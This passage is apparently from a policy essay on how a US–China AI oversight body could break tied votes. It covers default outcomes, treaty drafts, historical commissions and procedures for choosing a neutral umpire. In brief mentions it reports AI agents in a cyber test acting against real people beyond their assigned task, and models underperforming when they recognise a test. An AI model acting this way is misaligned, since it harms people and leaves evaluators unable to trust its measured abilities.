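A tied vote still produces an outcome when two governments won't let an outsider settle their disagreement. If a laboratory may release a model unless the joint body orders it to wait, a tie means it can go ahead. If the laboratory needs the body's permission, a tie means it must wait. The two states choose this default outcome when they write the agreement, usually before they know which of them it will favour.

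### A draft treaty with two vetoes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a body of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Their treaty would ban the largest training runs, perhaps for decades, and they accept that the political will for it does not exist. But the text covers many of the situations in which two states could deadlock, and the default outcome differs between clauses.

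The treaty's Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. Under Article III it acts by consensus, and a proposal without consensus fails. Each member can also veto the decisions of a technical body that does the daily work. The council appoints the head of that body for a four-year term and adopts its budget, but Article III has no fallback if the two states cannot agree on a head or a budget.

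A rule's effects can change over time even when a tie leaves the rule in place. The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The treaty restricts research to slow such improvements, but if progress continued at that rate for two years, a run at the limit would achieve what once took nine times as many operations. A state that wanted a lower limit would then need the other state's vote, and the other state could keep the old limit by refusing.

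Under the draft, if waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training limits, the size at which a cluster of chips needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. It is unclear whether one member could end it sooner, because Article III keeps the change in force for 30 days but also lets each member veto the technical body's decisions.

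A deadlock in the council blocks new restrictions on laboratories, but Article IV has the opposite default for training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either side may refuse or demand changes, so a deadlock between inspectors prevents the run from starting. Once a run is under way, deadlock favors the laboratory again. The technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities, but on the plain wording of Article III, the American or Chinese government could veto the order to keep its own run going.

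The weakest clause concerns challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site where one state suspects cheating. Any member of the treaty can request one, but the council must approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. Even if it consented, it would still have to approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues modelled this clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention has the reverse default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. In a council of two, that rule would require both votes to stop an inspection, so the accused state could not block it alone. Governments may want a veto as protection against harassment, but the draft already limits that risk by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

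Disputes fall under Article XI. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the complainant, it can ask the council to adjudicate, and the council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. But the United States and China both sit on the council, so if a finding needs consensus, as other council decisions do, either country could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also encourages states to take disputes to the World Court, but Article XI doesn't include an equivalent step.

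A state whose complaint is blocked may still be able to act. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence that another is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty may take "Protective Actions" on its own, without a prior vote. These include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The council reviews the action afterwards, when the state that acted could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues call force a last resort, and they hope states will wait for a ruling because the deadlines are short. But when the accuser and the accused hold the only two votes, the council may never reach a ruling, and the default outcome of a serious compliance dispute is then whatever the accuser is prepared to do alone.

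### How a default shapes the bargaining

Default outcomes also affect what the two sides will agree to before a vote. In the invented case of State B's new model, restricted release was worth 7 points to State A and 6 to State B, and each state's favourite outcome was worth 10 to it and nothing to the other. If a tie means immediate release, B can get 10 points by refusing every proposal, so it has no reason to accept 6. If a tie means a 90-day hold, A can get 10 points the same way and has no reason to accept 7, so restricted release fails under either default.

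A temporary hold can do better. Suppose a tie leads to a hold shorter than 90 days, after which B is free to release. Suppose also that the value of a hold changes evenly with its length, so that A gains one point and B loses one for every nine days.

| If the body ties | Value to A | Value to B | Who prefers restricted release (7 to A, 6 to B)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 0 | 10 | Only A |
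| 30-day hold | 3.3 | 6.7 | Only A |
| 45-day hold | 5 | 5 | Both |
| 90-day hold | 10 | 0 | Only B |

B prefers restricted release to any hold longer than 36 days, and A prefers it to any hold shorter than 63 days. A default hold between those lengths would give both states a reason to agree to restricted release, as would a coin toss between unrestricted release and the full hold. Thirty days, the length of the emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft, is slightly too short here, because B would lose 3.3 points by waiting and 4 by accepting the restrictions.

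The exact range depends on invented numbers. Real negotiators would not know each other's values, and both would have a reason to exaggerate how well they could live without a deal. In real negotiations too, though, a default helps the two sides compromise only if both like it less than the compromise.

The pressure on B to settle also weakens as the hold nears its end. If B loses 4 points from restricted release no matter when the release begins, it has a reason to settle during the first nine days of a 45-day hold. After that, fewer than 36 days remain and B does better by waiting for the hold to end. B's laboratory could also avoid the delay by notifying the body 45 days before it planned to release the model. A might not mind, since it would get its time for testing, but B would no longer have a reason to accept any restriction.

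The body also needs a rule for renewing the hold. If A could renew it alone, a temporary hold could last as long as A liked. If renewal needed both votes, B would refuse, and even a danger that testers discovered on the last day would extend the hold only if B agreed that it was a danger.

### A benefit that lapses unless the body renews it

Under a reversed default, a state loses a benefit unless the body votes to continue it. The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, including China and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council ended its sanctions on Iran. Under the Council's ordinary rules, China or Russia could have vetoed any later attempt to restore them.

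The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) got around that veto. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. Unless the Council then passed a resolution within 30 days to *continue* the sanctions relief, the old sanctions returned automatically, which diplomats called the snapback. A permanent member that wanted sanctions could therefore restore them by vetoing that resolution, and China and Russia could not use their own vetoes to keep the relief in place.

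The same resolution had a different default for some nuclear trade with Iran. When a commission of the deal's members made a recommendation on a sale, it counted as approved unless the Council rejected it within five working days.

A complaint was supposed to pass through several stages before it reached the Security Council. The commission had 15 days to resolve it, and foreign ministers could have another 15. A three-member Advisory Board could also consider the complaint, alongside the ministers or instead of them. Each side of the dispute chose one member and the third was independent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The board's opinion was not binding. It could influence how governments voted, but it could not pause the deadlines. The commission had five days to consider the opinion, and the Council promised only to take it into account.

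The members could extend the early deadlines by consensus for as long as they liked. France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process against Iran on 14 January 2020, and within three weeks the parties had extended the talks indefinitely, according to a timeline by the research site Iran Watch. Iran and the three European countries also disagreed about whether anyone had used the procedure before. Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* supports the European view.

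In late August 2025 the three European governments notified the Security Council, which started the 30-day period. On 19 September South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put the resolution to continue sanctions relief to a vote. It needed nine votes and received four, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria (Mishra, *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote*, 2025). A week later China and Russia proposed extending the deal by six months, but their draft failed by four votes to nine, with two abstentions (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025).

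The Europeans were in the same position as A when the default is a hold. Western members seemed to oppose the extension because the draft demanded no concessions from Iran, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. Since sanctions would return if nobody acted, the Europeans could set conditions for an extension and let the deadline pass when nobody met them.

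China and Russia replied that the snapback was void because the Europeans had lost the right to use it by breaking their own commitments under the deal. Russia's ambassador added that the three governments had skipped the deal's dispute procedure (UN News, 2025). Resolution 2231 set out what would follow a notification, but it named nobody to decide whether a notification was valid.

That gap mattered more after 18 October 2025. Under the resolution's text, both the resolution and all Council involvement with Iran's nuclear programme would end on that date unless the old sanctions had already returned. UN sanctions on Iran therefore remained in force if the snapback was valid, but had ended for good if it was void. In September 2026 Russia was still telling the Council that the matter had closed the previous October, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions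 panel in contentious session*.

The reversed default restored the old sanctions without China's vote, but monitoring them was still subject to ordinary vetoes. The sanctions came with a panel of experts to monitor them, but the Council had to appoint the experts by consensus and for a year could not agree on anyone. On 17 September 2026, China and Russia vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

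In 2015 China accepted a procedure that took away its own veto on a security matter, but it refused to recognise the result when others used that procedure. China had also accepted it for Iran's nuclear programme rather than its own, and the Security Council declared in Resolution 2231 that the terms of the Iran deal set no precedent for any other state.

A US–China body would need a benefit that both sides valued enough to protect. The annual review of American access to Chinese audit papers works similarly, because Chinese companies could lose their American listings if access ended. For AI, each state might let the other's companies sell models in its market for one year at a time, renewable only if both agreed. That would put pressure on a state that relied on the other's market, but either government could also let market access lapse over an unrelated dispute. If the benefit were permission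 to release a particular model, a lapse would be a hold, and A would again have no reason to compromise.

### US–Soviet commissions without a referee

The United States and the Soviet Union had an equal-seat body for arms control. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each side's defences against nuclear missiles and created a Standing Consultative Commission where the two could discuss doubts about compliance. The commission could not rule on anything, so if the two commissioners disagreed, they took the dispute back to their governments.

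The commission helped clarify unclear rules. Most early American complaints were about Soviet conduct that the treaty did not clearly allow or forbid, and the two sides settled some of them by writing agreed statements, such as one on what counted as testing equipment "in ABM mode", according to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). After the Soviet Union broke up, negotiators from the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics used the commission to define which regional missile defences the treaty did not limit. They finished the technical text in August 1997, but their governments still had to approve and ratify it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Progress in Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Talks*.

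A charge of outright cheating was much harder to settle. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help run a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked for work to stop until the two sides resolved the dispute. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless", according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

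Some Soviet officials recognized that the radar violated the treaty. Vitaly Katayev wrote in a December 1986 note, which George Washington University has published in translation, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inland. Before a 1988 review of the treaty, the negotiator Viktor Karpov privately told an American counterpart that the radar was in the wrong place. He suggested blocking part of its beam and letting Americans inspect the result, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

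An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission and the Soviets determined not to make one. By then it was no longer much about facts or the meaning of the treaty, so more evidence would not have helped much. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, had complained that the commission was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" when the problem was violations.

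The United States eventually linked the radar to other negotiations. When the 1988 review ended without agreement, the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. It also threatened to declare a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation", and the Soviet Union announced that it would demolish the radar.

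Asia Times credits steady American pressure for this. Shevardnadze presented the admission as part of a new policy of acknowledging mistakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The two explanations are compatible, and without Moscow's change of policy the pressure might have continued years longer.

Six years passed between the first complaint and the admission. The United States could wait because such radars take years to build and this one was not due to operate until 1988. A laboratory can release a finished model in a day, and if it publishes the weights it cannot take them back. A purely consultative commission is therefore a poor way to stop a release that is days away. It would suit disputes over the wording of a test or the definition of an incident, where both sides may gain from a clear rule.

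### Sending the dispute to the leaders

When delegates cannot agree, an agreement can refer the question to ministers or heads of government. The 2020 US–China trade deal similarly provided for consultations at successively higher levels, with no adjudicator at the top. Leaders can give orders that delegates cannot, which matters because in both countries the people who know how to test frontier models lack authority over those models.

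Leaders can also trade one subject for another. A Soviet paper prepared for a summit, also published by George Washington University, proposed dismantling the Krasnoyarsk equipment as a last resort if both countries promised not to leave the missile treaty for ten years. No commissioner could have offered that bargain. The lesser American accusations did not need leaders' time at a summit, and the paper advised leaving them to the commission.

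In the invented case with release as the default, A gains 7 points from restricted release and B loses 4. A's leader could offer B something unrelated, such as lower tariffs, that is worth more than 4 points to B and takes fewer than 7 from A. Both would then prefer the deal to a tie. Relaxing US export controls on AI chips is probably the concession China wants most. The United States has kept those controls out of the current talks, but a president could bring them back in.

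The leaders may disagree as well, since referral does not add a third vote, so the agreement needs a default outcome for that case too. It also needs one for the period while the leaders are deciding. This interim default gives one side a strong reason to prolong the talks. That side is B if B may release its model in the meantime, and A if B must wait.

Summits may also come too late. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and next in Washington about four months later, in late September, so a 90-day hold could have begun and ended between meetings. A fixed deadline for ministers, like the 15 days in the Iran deal, would be quicker, but only if the two sides could not keep extending it.

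Leaders also tend to settle for wording that officials then have to interpret. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump spoke of after he and Xi met again, in Shenzhen in November 2026, came without a definition. A statement like that may improve relations, but a tester could not use it to decide whether a particular model had crossed a threshold. Referral can even make a technical dispute harder to settle, because a leader who has publicly defended a model loses more by giving way than an official would. Delegates may also stop compromising if they expect their leaders to get better terms. The body might therefore reserve referral for questions about priorities and keep disputes over test scores at a lower level.

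### Leaving the agreement

A state that dislikes every available outcome can leave. Arms control treaties commonly allow a state to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Each state makes that judgement for itself, much as it would under a self-judging security exception. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing its need for defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

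*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of earlier treaties and proposes some for an agreement that caps the computing used to train a model. It assumes the members would be China and the NATO countries, not only the US and China. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Until then, a member could withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice.

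Finke chose a notice period of four months because a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up with the members and start building a data centre to house them. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when building began would be free to respond by the time it ended. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at about the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites. If construction becomes faster, the notice period would need to be even shorter by the same reasoning.

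A hold would be weaker if a member could leave the body on very short notice. If B could leave on 30 days' notice, it could release its model two months before a 90-day hold ended. With four months' notice, the hold would end before B could leave, so B would gain nothing on that model by leaving. B might still leave to escape future holds, and threatening to do so could persuade A to accept less.

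Scher and colleagues make leaving much harder. Their treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, or place them under control that the council approves. Afterwards it could still face Protective Actions. They want these terms, which they say go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties, because one departure could restart a race. But the United States or China would have to dismantle much of its AI industry to leave lawfully, and might well break the agreement instead. Finke warns more generally that giving a treaty's members too little freedom makes violations more likely.

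The two proposals also have opposite defaults if the members never agree on when AI development is safe enough to resume. Scher and colleagues' treaty has no end date, and its limits stay until both council members vote to change them, so the more cautious state can keep them by withholding its vote. Finke's agreement ends after five years unless its members extend it, which lets the state most eager to build end the limits by refusing an extension.

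## How two rivals can choose a third-country umpire

An umpire from a third country could settle some disputes that would otherwise be decided by a default rule, but someone has to appoint the umpire. If the body appoints by vote, State A nominates one person, State B nominates another, and the vote ties like any other. If State B may release its model while the post is empty, it can object to every candidate until the release date.

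A deadlock over appointments can last for years, as it did in Spain when the main parties could not form the two-thirds majority in parliament needed to renew several judicial bodies (Barberà and Coelho, 2024, *Mechanisms to Appoint Arbitrator Panels or Sets of Judges by Compromise*). Barberà and Coelho also describe a common practice in commercial arbitration, in which each side names one arbitrator and those two agree on a third. For two rival governments, that might only pass the disagreement on to the two arbitrators they picked.

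Other procedures don't require the sides to agree on a name. Each side strikes, ranks or picks candidates, and the rules determine from those choices who is appointed. These procedures need deadlines, and a side that misses one must lose its turn. Otherwise, a government could block the appointment by doing nothing.

### Five candidates, three procedures

Suppose A and B have a list of five candidates, and each knows how the other ranks them.

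| Rank | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q |
| 2 | Q | S |
| 3 | R | P |
| 4 | S | R |
| 5 | T | T |

Q is the natural compromise, as B's favourite and A's second choice. Neither state wants T, who knows little about testing models.

Under **alternate striking**, the states take turns removing a name until one is left. If A goes first and each state always removes the candidate it likes least, A strikes T, B strikes R, A strikes S and B strikes P, which leaves Q. But A can do better by striking Q first and leaving T for B to remove. If B responds by striking P, A strikes S, and B is left with R or T, both of whom it likes less than P. So even B's best reply leaves P, A's favourite. If B goes first, it can use the same tactic and strike P, which leads to Q. The two states might therefore argue about who goes first before discussing any candidates.

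Arbitration agencies commonly use a procedure that *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) calls **veto-rank**. Each side privately strikes two of the five names and ranks the other three, and the surviving candidate with the lowest total rank wins. If both states are honest, A strikes S and T while B strikes R and T. P and Q survive, and Q wins with a total of 3 (second for A, first for B) against 4 for P.

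A can cheat here too, by striking Q and T and ranking P first, R second and S third. If B is honest, P and S remain with totals of 4 and 5, so P wins. B can protect itself by striking P and R. But if A also cheats, only S remains, though both states would have preferred Q. A gets its fourth choice because it struck Q, a candidate it liked. Under alternate striking, A could have seen B's moves and adjusted.

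Under **shortlisting**, one state cuts the list of five candidates to three and the other picks from those. If A honestly lists its top three, P, Q and R, B picks Q. A does better by listing P, R and T, because B then picks P. If B writes the shortlist, it can offer Q, S and T, and A picks Q. The state that writes the shortlist can always get its favourite among the other's top three by filling the remaining places with people the other likes less. This manipulation is limited, because the state that picks never has to accept either of its bottom two.

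The advantage of writing the shortlist disappears when the two rankings are exact opposites. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) shows that shortlisting then produces the middle candidate, whoever writes the list. The paper extends the idea to teams, where one side divides the candidates into groups and the other picks one person from each. Suppose nine candidates stand in a line from most favourable to A to most favourable to B, and the umpire is a team of three. If one state forms groups of two, three and three, leaving one candidate out, the team will consist of the second, fifth and eighth in the line, whichever state does the dividing. US and Chinese preferences may be nearly opposite on a candidate's political leanings, but they are probably less opposed on competence, since both governments would lose from an umpire who misread the tests.

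### How people used these procedures in a laboratory

De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight wanted a procedure that would never pick an umpire when another candidate was better for both sides, and never give either side someone below the middle of its own ranking. They proved that no procedure in which both sides move at the same time can guarantee this when each side plays its best response to the other. Letting the sides take turns solves the problem. Any two-step procedure that meets both conditions whichever side moves first must produce the same outcomes as shortlisting.

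There are also signs of strategic ranking in real arbitrations. New Jersey's public employment commission used veto-rank between 1985 and 1996, and its records include 249 cases in which the same two arbitrators appeared on two of an employer's lists and neither had been chosen in between. In roughly a third of these cases, the employer reversed its ranking of the pair. Some employers may just have changed their minds, so the reversals don't prove that they were ranking strategically.

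De Clippel and colleagues ran a cleaner test with 158 undergraduates at New York University. Seventy used veto-rank and 88 used shortlisting. Each played 40 rounds, with a new random partner every round. Each pair chose one of five options, which were worth $1.00, $0.75, $0.50, $0.25 or nothing to each player. The players went through four combinations of preferences. In the table, an outcome is poor if it failed at least one of the two conditions.

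| The two players' preferences | Honest play in veto-rank | Poor outcomes, veto-rank | Poor outcomes, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only on the top two options | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the top three, with the same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed, with different favourites | 26% | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better in every row, though the difference in the third was not statistically significant. Its lead in the first row came from inexperienced players. Among groups who met exactly opposed preferences early in the session, 41% of outcomes were poor under veto-rank and 21% under shortlisting, but among groups who met them late, the figures were 11% and 13%. In the fourth row, practice helped only under shortlisting, where poor outcomes fell from 16% to 6%, while under veto-rank they rose from 19% to 24%. Where the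 players' interests were not exactly opposed, a pair earned only three to five cents more per round with shortlisting.

The third row is the most interesting for two governments. Both players ranked the same option second, which made it an obvious compromise, but the player who wrote the shortlist could leave it out and offer their own favourite with two bad options. Some players who received such a list deliberately picked a bad option, which cost both players money. De Clippel and colleagues attribute this to resentment of a greedy offer, because players rarely did it in the second row, where no compromise was available. Many list-writers may have foreseen this risk, since 42% included the compromise although a purely selfish player would have left it out.

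If A leaves Q off its shortlist, B could similarly pick T out of spite, but B would more likely walk out. The students could not walk out, because every round ended with one of the five options. A government may prefer no umpire to any of the candidates, especially if it also prefers the default outcome. So the experiment is decent evidence that shortlisting beats veto-rank once both sides have committed to appointing someone, but it can't show whether they would commit.

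### Who writes the shortlist, and how long it is

With shortlisting, the states are still left to argue about who writes the list, and in the example that determines whether P or Q is chosen. They could toss a coin, but who writes the list would matter much less under a rule that Barberà and Coelho describe and credit to the economist Hervé Moulin. One state sets the length of the shortlist, and the other then chooses whether to write the list or pick from it.

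Suppose B sets the length. If it chooses three names or fewer, A will write the list and get P. If it chooses all five, A will pick from the list and again get P. But with four names, the state that writes the list can leave out only one candidate, so it cannot exclude both of the other state's top two. A can then get only Q, whether it writes the list or picks from it, so B chooses four. If A sets the length instead, B can get Q whatever length A chooses, so Q, the compromise candidate, wins in both cases.

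In another version, both states submit lists simultaneously, and the longer one becomes the shortlist from which the other state picks. A state that wants to write the shortlist therefore has to offer the other a wide choice. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) uses a related rule, in which a side may reject a list only by offering one at least as long. If A offers P, R and T, B can reply with Q, S and T, from which A must choose, and A takes Q. The paper's proof covers choices along a continuous range, not short lists of people, but the rule produces the compromise here too.

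These rules also reduce the influence of whoever compiles the original list. In ordinary shortlisting, a list of seven leads to a shortlist of four, so the state that writes the shortlist can leave the other with its fourth choice. Adding two hopeless candidates to a list of five would therefore help the state that writes the shortlist. Under the compromise rules, the result depends on how high each state ranks the serious candidates, so adding hopeless names at the bottom changes nothing. Barberà and Coelho (2021), in *Compromising on compromise rules*, list this resistance to strategic additions as an advantage of their methods. The drawback is complexity. Officials would have to work out the other side's reply before choosing the length of the shortlist, and ministers might distrust a rule that needs a worked example to explain it.

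### Rosters and outside appointments

The methods described so far start from a list of candidates, but the two states may not agree on one in the middle of a dispute. They could agree on a standing roster of perhaps ten or fifteen people when they set up the body, before either knows whether the first disputed model will be its own or its rival's. Each government then has some reason to accept strict testers on the roster, since it may want one for the other side's model.

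A roster goes out of date. Someone with no ties to either country in January may be working for an American laboratory by June, and an expert on last year's models may know little about this year's. If each new name needs both governments' consent, the deadlock gradually returns. The governments could instead agree on substitutes at the start and let each side remove one or two people a year without giving reasons. The next substitute would then fill the empty place.

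When a dispute arises, both sides should see all the available names before striking any. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (2021) compares two ways of choosing American juries. Lawyers either see every potential juror before using their vetoes or consider jurors one at a time. In the paper's model, seeing everyone first was better at excluding people with extreme views but generally produced juries with fewer members of a minority group. When choosing a single umpire, excluding extreme views probably matters more than minority representation.

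The states could also let an outside authority appoint the umpire if their own procedure fails, as the head of the WTO does for trade panels when the parties can't agree. But a state that expects to like the authority's choice has an incentive to make the earlier steps fail. The agreement could reduce that incentive by limiting the authority to candidates neither side has struck. In the example, if both sides strike honestly, those candidates would be P and Q. A would gain something if the authority chose P, but B would still get its third choice rather than someone it had struck. Drawing lots among the remaining candidates would remove the need to trust an outside authority.

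### Who could do the work

An umpire on a disputed capability threshold must be able to test a frontier model, or at least tell whether someone else has tested it properly. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, is the obvious candidate outside the two powers. It has tested frontier models for three years, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that it is well placed to be an "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it. They add that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar organisations.

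But the British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its testing depends on companies' cooperation. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, nearly a fifth of a 90-day hold.

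Britain can test some models without permission because anyone can download their weights. Its AI Security Institute evaluated two such models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Any country with enough chips and skilled staff could run tests like these. They are better evidence of a country's skill than of its independence, because an umpire would usually have to rule before release, when even a model whose weights will be published is still on its developer's computers. A third country could then test it only with help from the laboratory or its government, so the agreement itself would have to guarantee access.

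Even skilled testers make serious mistakes. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests, going well beyond their assigned task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring. It could resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If it had been the only qualified institute available, an umpire might have had to wait weeks for testing to resume.

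Universities and individual scientists have different weaknesses.

| Possible umpire | Technical skill | Computing | Dependence on either power | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institute | Strong if it has tested frontier models | Its government can pay for it | Needs companies' cooperation, and its government may be an ally of one side | Staff may hold their own country's |
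| University group | Often strong on methods, with less practice on unreleased models | Usually limited or borrowed | Grants, students and computing may come from either country | Usually none |
| Individual scientist | Varies a good deal | None of their own | Employers, investments and co-authors are fairly easy to check | Usually none, though both governments could approve one person |

Requiring clearance is awkward because each government trusts its own vetting. A British official might see the classified American benchmark more easily than a Brazilian professor, but China would probably count that as a reason to strike the official. Japan's institute would face an extra difficulty, since Chinese officials have objected to a Japanese judge's role in the South China Sea case.

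It may therefore be better to appoint a person and let that person hire an institute. The two governments would compare candidates' careers, which are easier to check than a whole organisation's loyalties, and the umpire would use the institute's staff and chips. The institute could run its tests with Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, so that both governments could read the code. Evaluators in several countries, including the United States, already use Inspect. The umpire would still depend on whoever supplies the computers, but both sides would know who that was before they chose.

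### If nobody is neutral

Perhaps any neutral umpire would know too little to be useful. People learn to test frontier models by working with them, and the companies that make the strongest ones are American or Chinese. The British institute, for example, became skilled through its access to American models, and China could hold that access against it.

The selection procedures offer a partial answer, because they use only the two states' rankings and don't measure neutrality. Q might lean towards B, which would explain why B ranks Q first, but A would still rather have Q than R, S or T. The two states need somebody both can accept over the realistic alternatives, and a person with known ties to both countries might suit them better than a stranger to the field.

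However, whether both governments can accept the umpire depends on the list of candidates. If all five lean towards A, the middle one does too, and B would be right to reject the whole list. Each government therefore needs an equal part in drawing it up. Mutual acceptance also does not guarantee competence. If both governments feared an embarrassing finding, they might rank T first because T was unlikely to find anything, and any of these procedures would then appoint T. The agreement could prevent that by setting a minimum qualification, such as having led tests on a model of similar ability, which neither side could waive for a favourite.

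A government that had helped choose the umpire from a shortlist could still disobey an unwelcome answer, but it could not use the umpire's selection as an excuse. Chinese officials could complain about the selection of the South China Sea tribunal because a Japanese judge had picked most of its members.

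## What a technical umpire would rule on, and with what force

Even an umpire whom both governments accept needs a defined job. India and Pakistan have tried such an umpire on a security-sensitive subject. Their 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers lets an engineer from a third country rule on technical disputes over dams. India followed the first such ruling, in 2007, but in 2025 it stopped taking part in a second case, which it had brought itself.

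### From a tied vote to an answer

Suppose State A says that State B's new model crosses the capability threshold, State B denies it, and the vote ties. If both governments must agree before the question goes to the umpire, B can refuse and leave the tie unbroken. Either side therefore needs the power to refer a question alone. Under the Indus treaty, each country has one commissioner on a joint commission, and either commissioner can take a technical difference to the neutral expert without the other's consent, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). A US–China agreement could discourage nuisance referrals by capping how many each side may make in a year.

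The governments can also deadlock over how to word the question for the umpire. A would like to ask whether the model is dangerous, while B would like to ask whether A has proved that it is. They could avoid this by writing standard questions into an annex when they sign the agreement, with blanks for the model's name and the date. An annex to the Indus treaty lists the subjects on which a neutral expert may rule, and if India and Pakistan disagree about whether a question is on the list, the expert decides that too.

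B would then give the umpire the evidence the annex requires. If B may release its model in the meantime, it has a reason to delay, so the umpire needs a short deadline and a way to deal with missing evidence. For example, the umpire could presume that a model has crossed the threshold if its developer won't allow testing.

If the agreement makes the 90-day wait automatic above the threshold, the wait starts when the umpire rules that the threshold has been crossed. If the agreement doesn't make it automatic, the two governments go back to a vote that will probably tie again.

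### Narrow and broad questions

An umpire could answer some questions about a model with little more than a test report. Others would require the umpire to make policy.

| Question for the umpire | What the umpire needs | What the two sides could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model solve at least 100 of the 200 agreed tasks? | The model, the tasks and the agreed tools | Whether the test ran properly |
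| Does the threshold cover the model together with its customers' tools? | The agreement and its drafting history | What the governments meant |
| Could the model help a novice plan a biological attack? | Trials with people, and expert judgement | Which novices, and how much help counts |
| Is the model safe to release? | All of the above, and a view on acceptable risk | Almost everything |

Even the question in the top row could be disputed. Suppose the model solves 108 of the 200 tasks, or 54%. If those tasks are a sample of all the tasks that testers might have set, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the model's underlying success rate could be below half. A could argue that 54 is more than 50, and B that the result proves nothing. Cutting the margin to two points would take about 2,400 tasks. It is simpler to agree beforehand that a model crosses the threshold if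 it solves at least 100 of the 200 tasks, whatever the margin of error.

Whether a model is safe to release is partly a dispute about priorities, so two competent engineers could read the same logs and disagree.

Narrow questions have the opposite weakness, because the umpire may answer one correctly and still learn little about the danger. The tasks may be out of date, the testers may fail to get the model's best performance, and a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability. The umpire could report such doubts without legal effect. The governments could also replace the tasks every few months, but if both must agree, a state that benefits from an old test can block the change.

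MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back*, suggests that a neutral technical body set standards on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that separate, authorised auditors test models against them. This would keep the auditors out of policy, but the standards body would have to decide how much risk is too much. If the two governments kept that decision for themselves, they could tie over it.

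### The Baglihar dam

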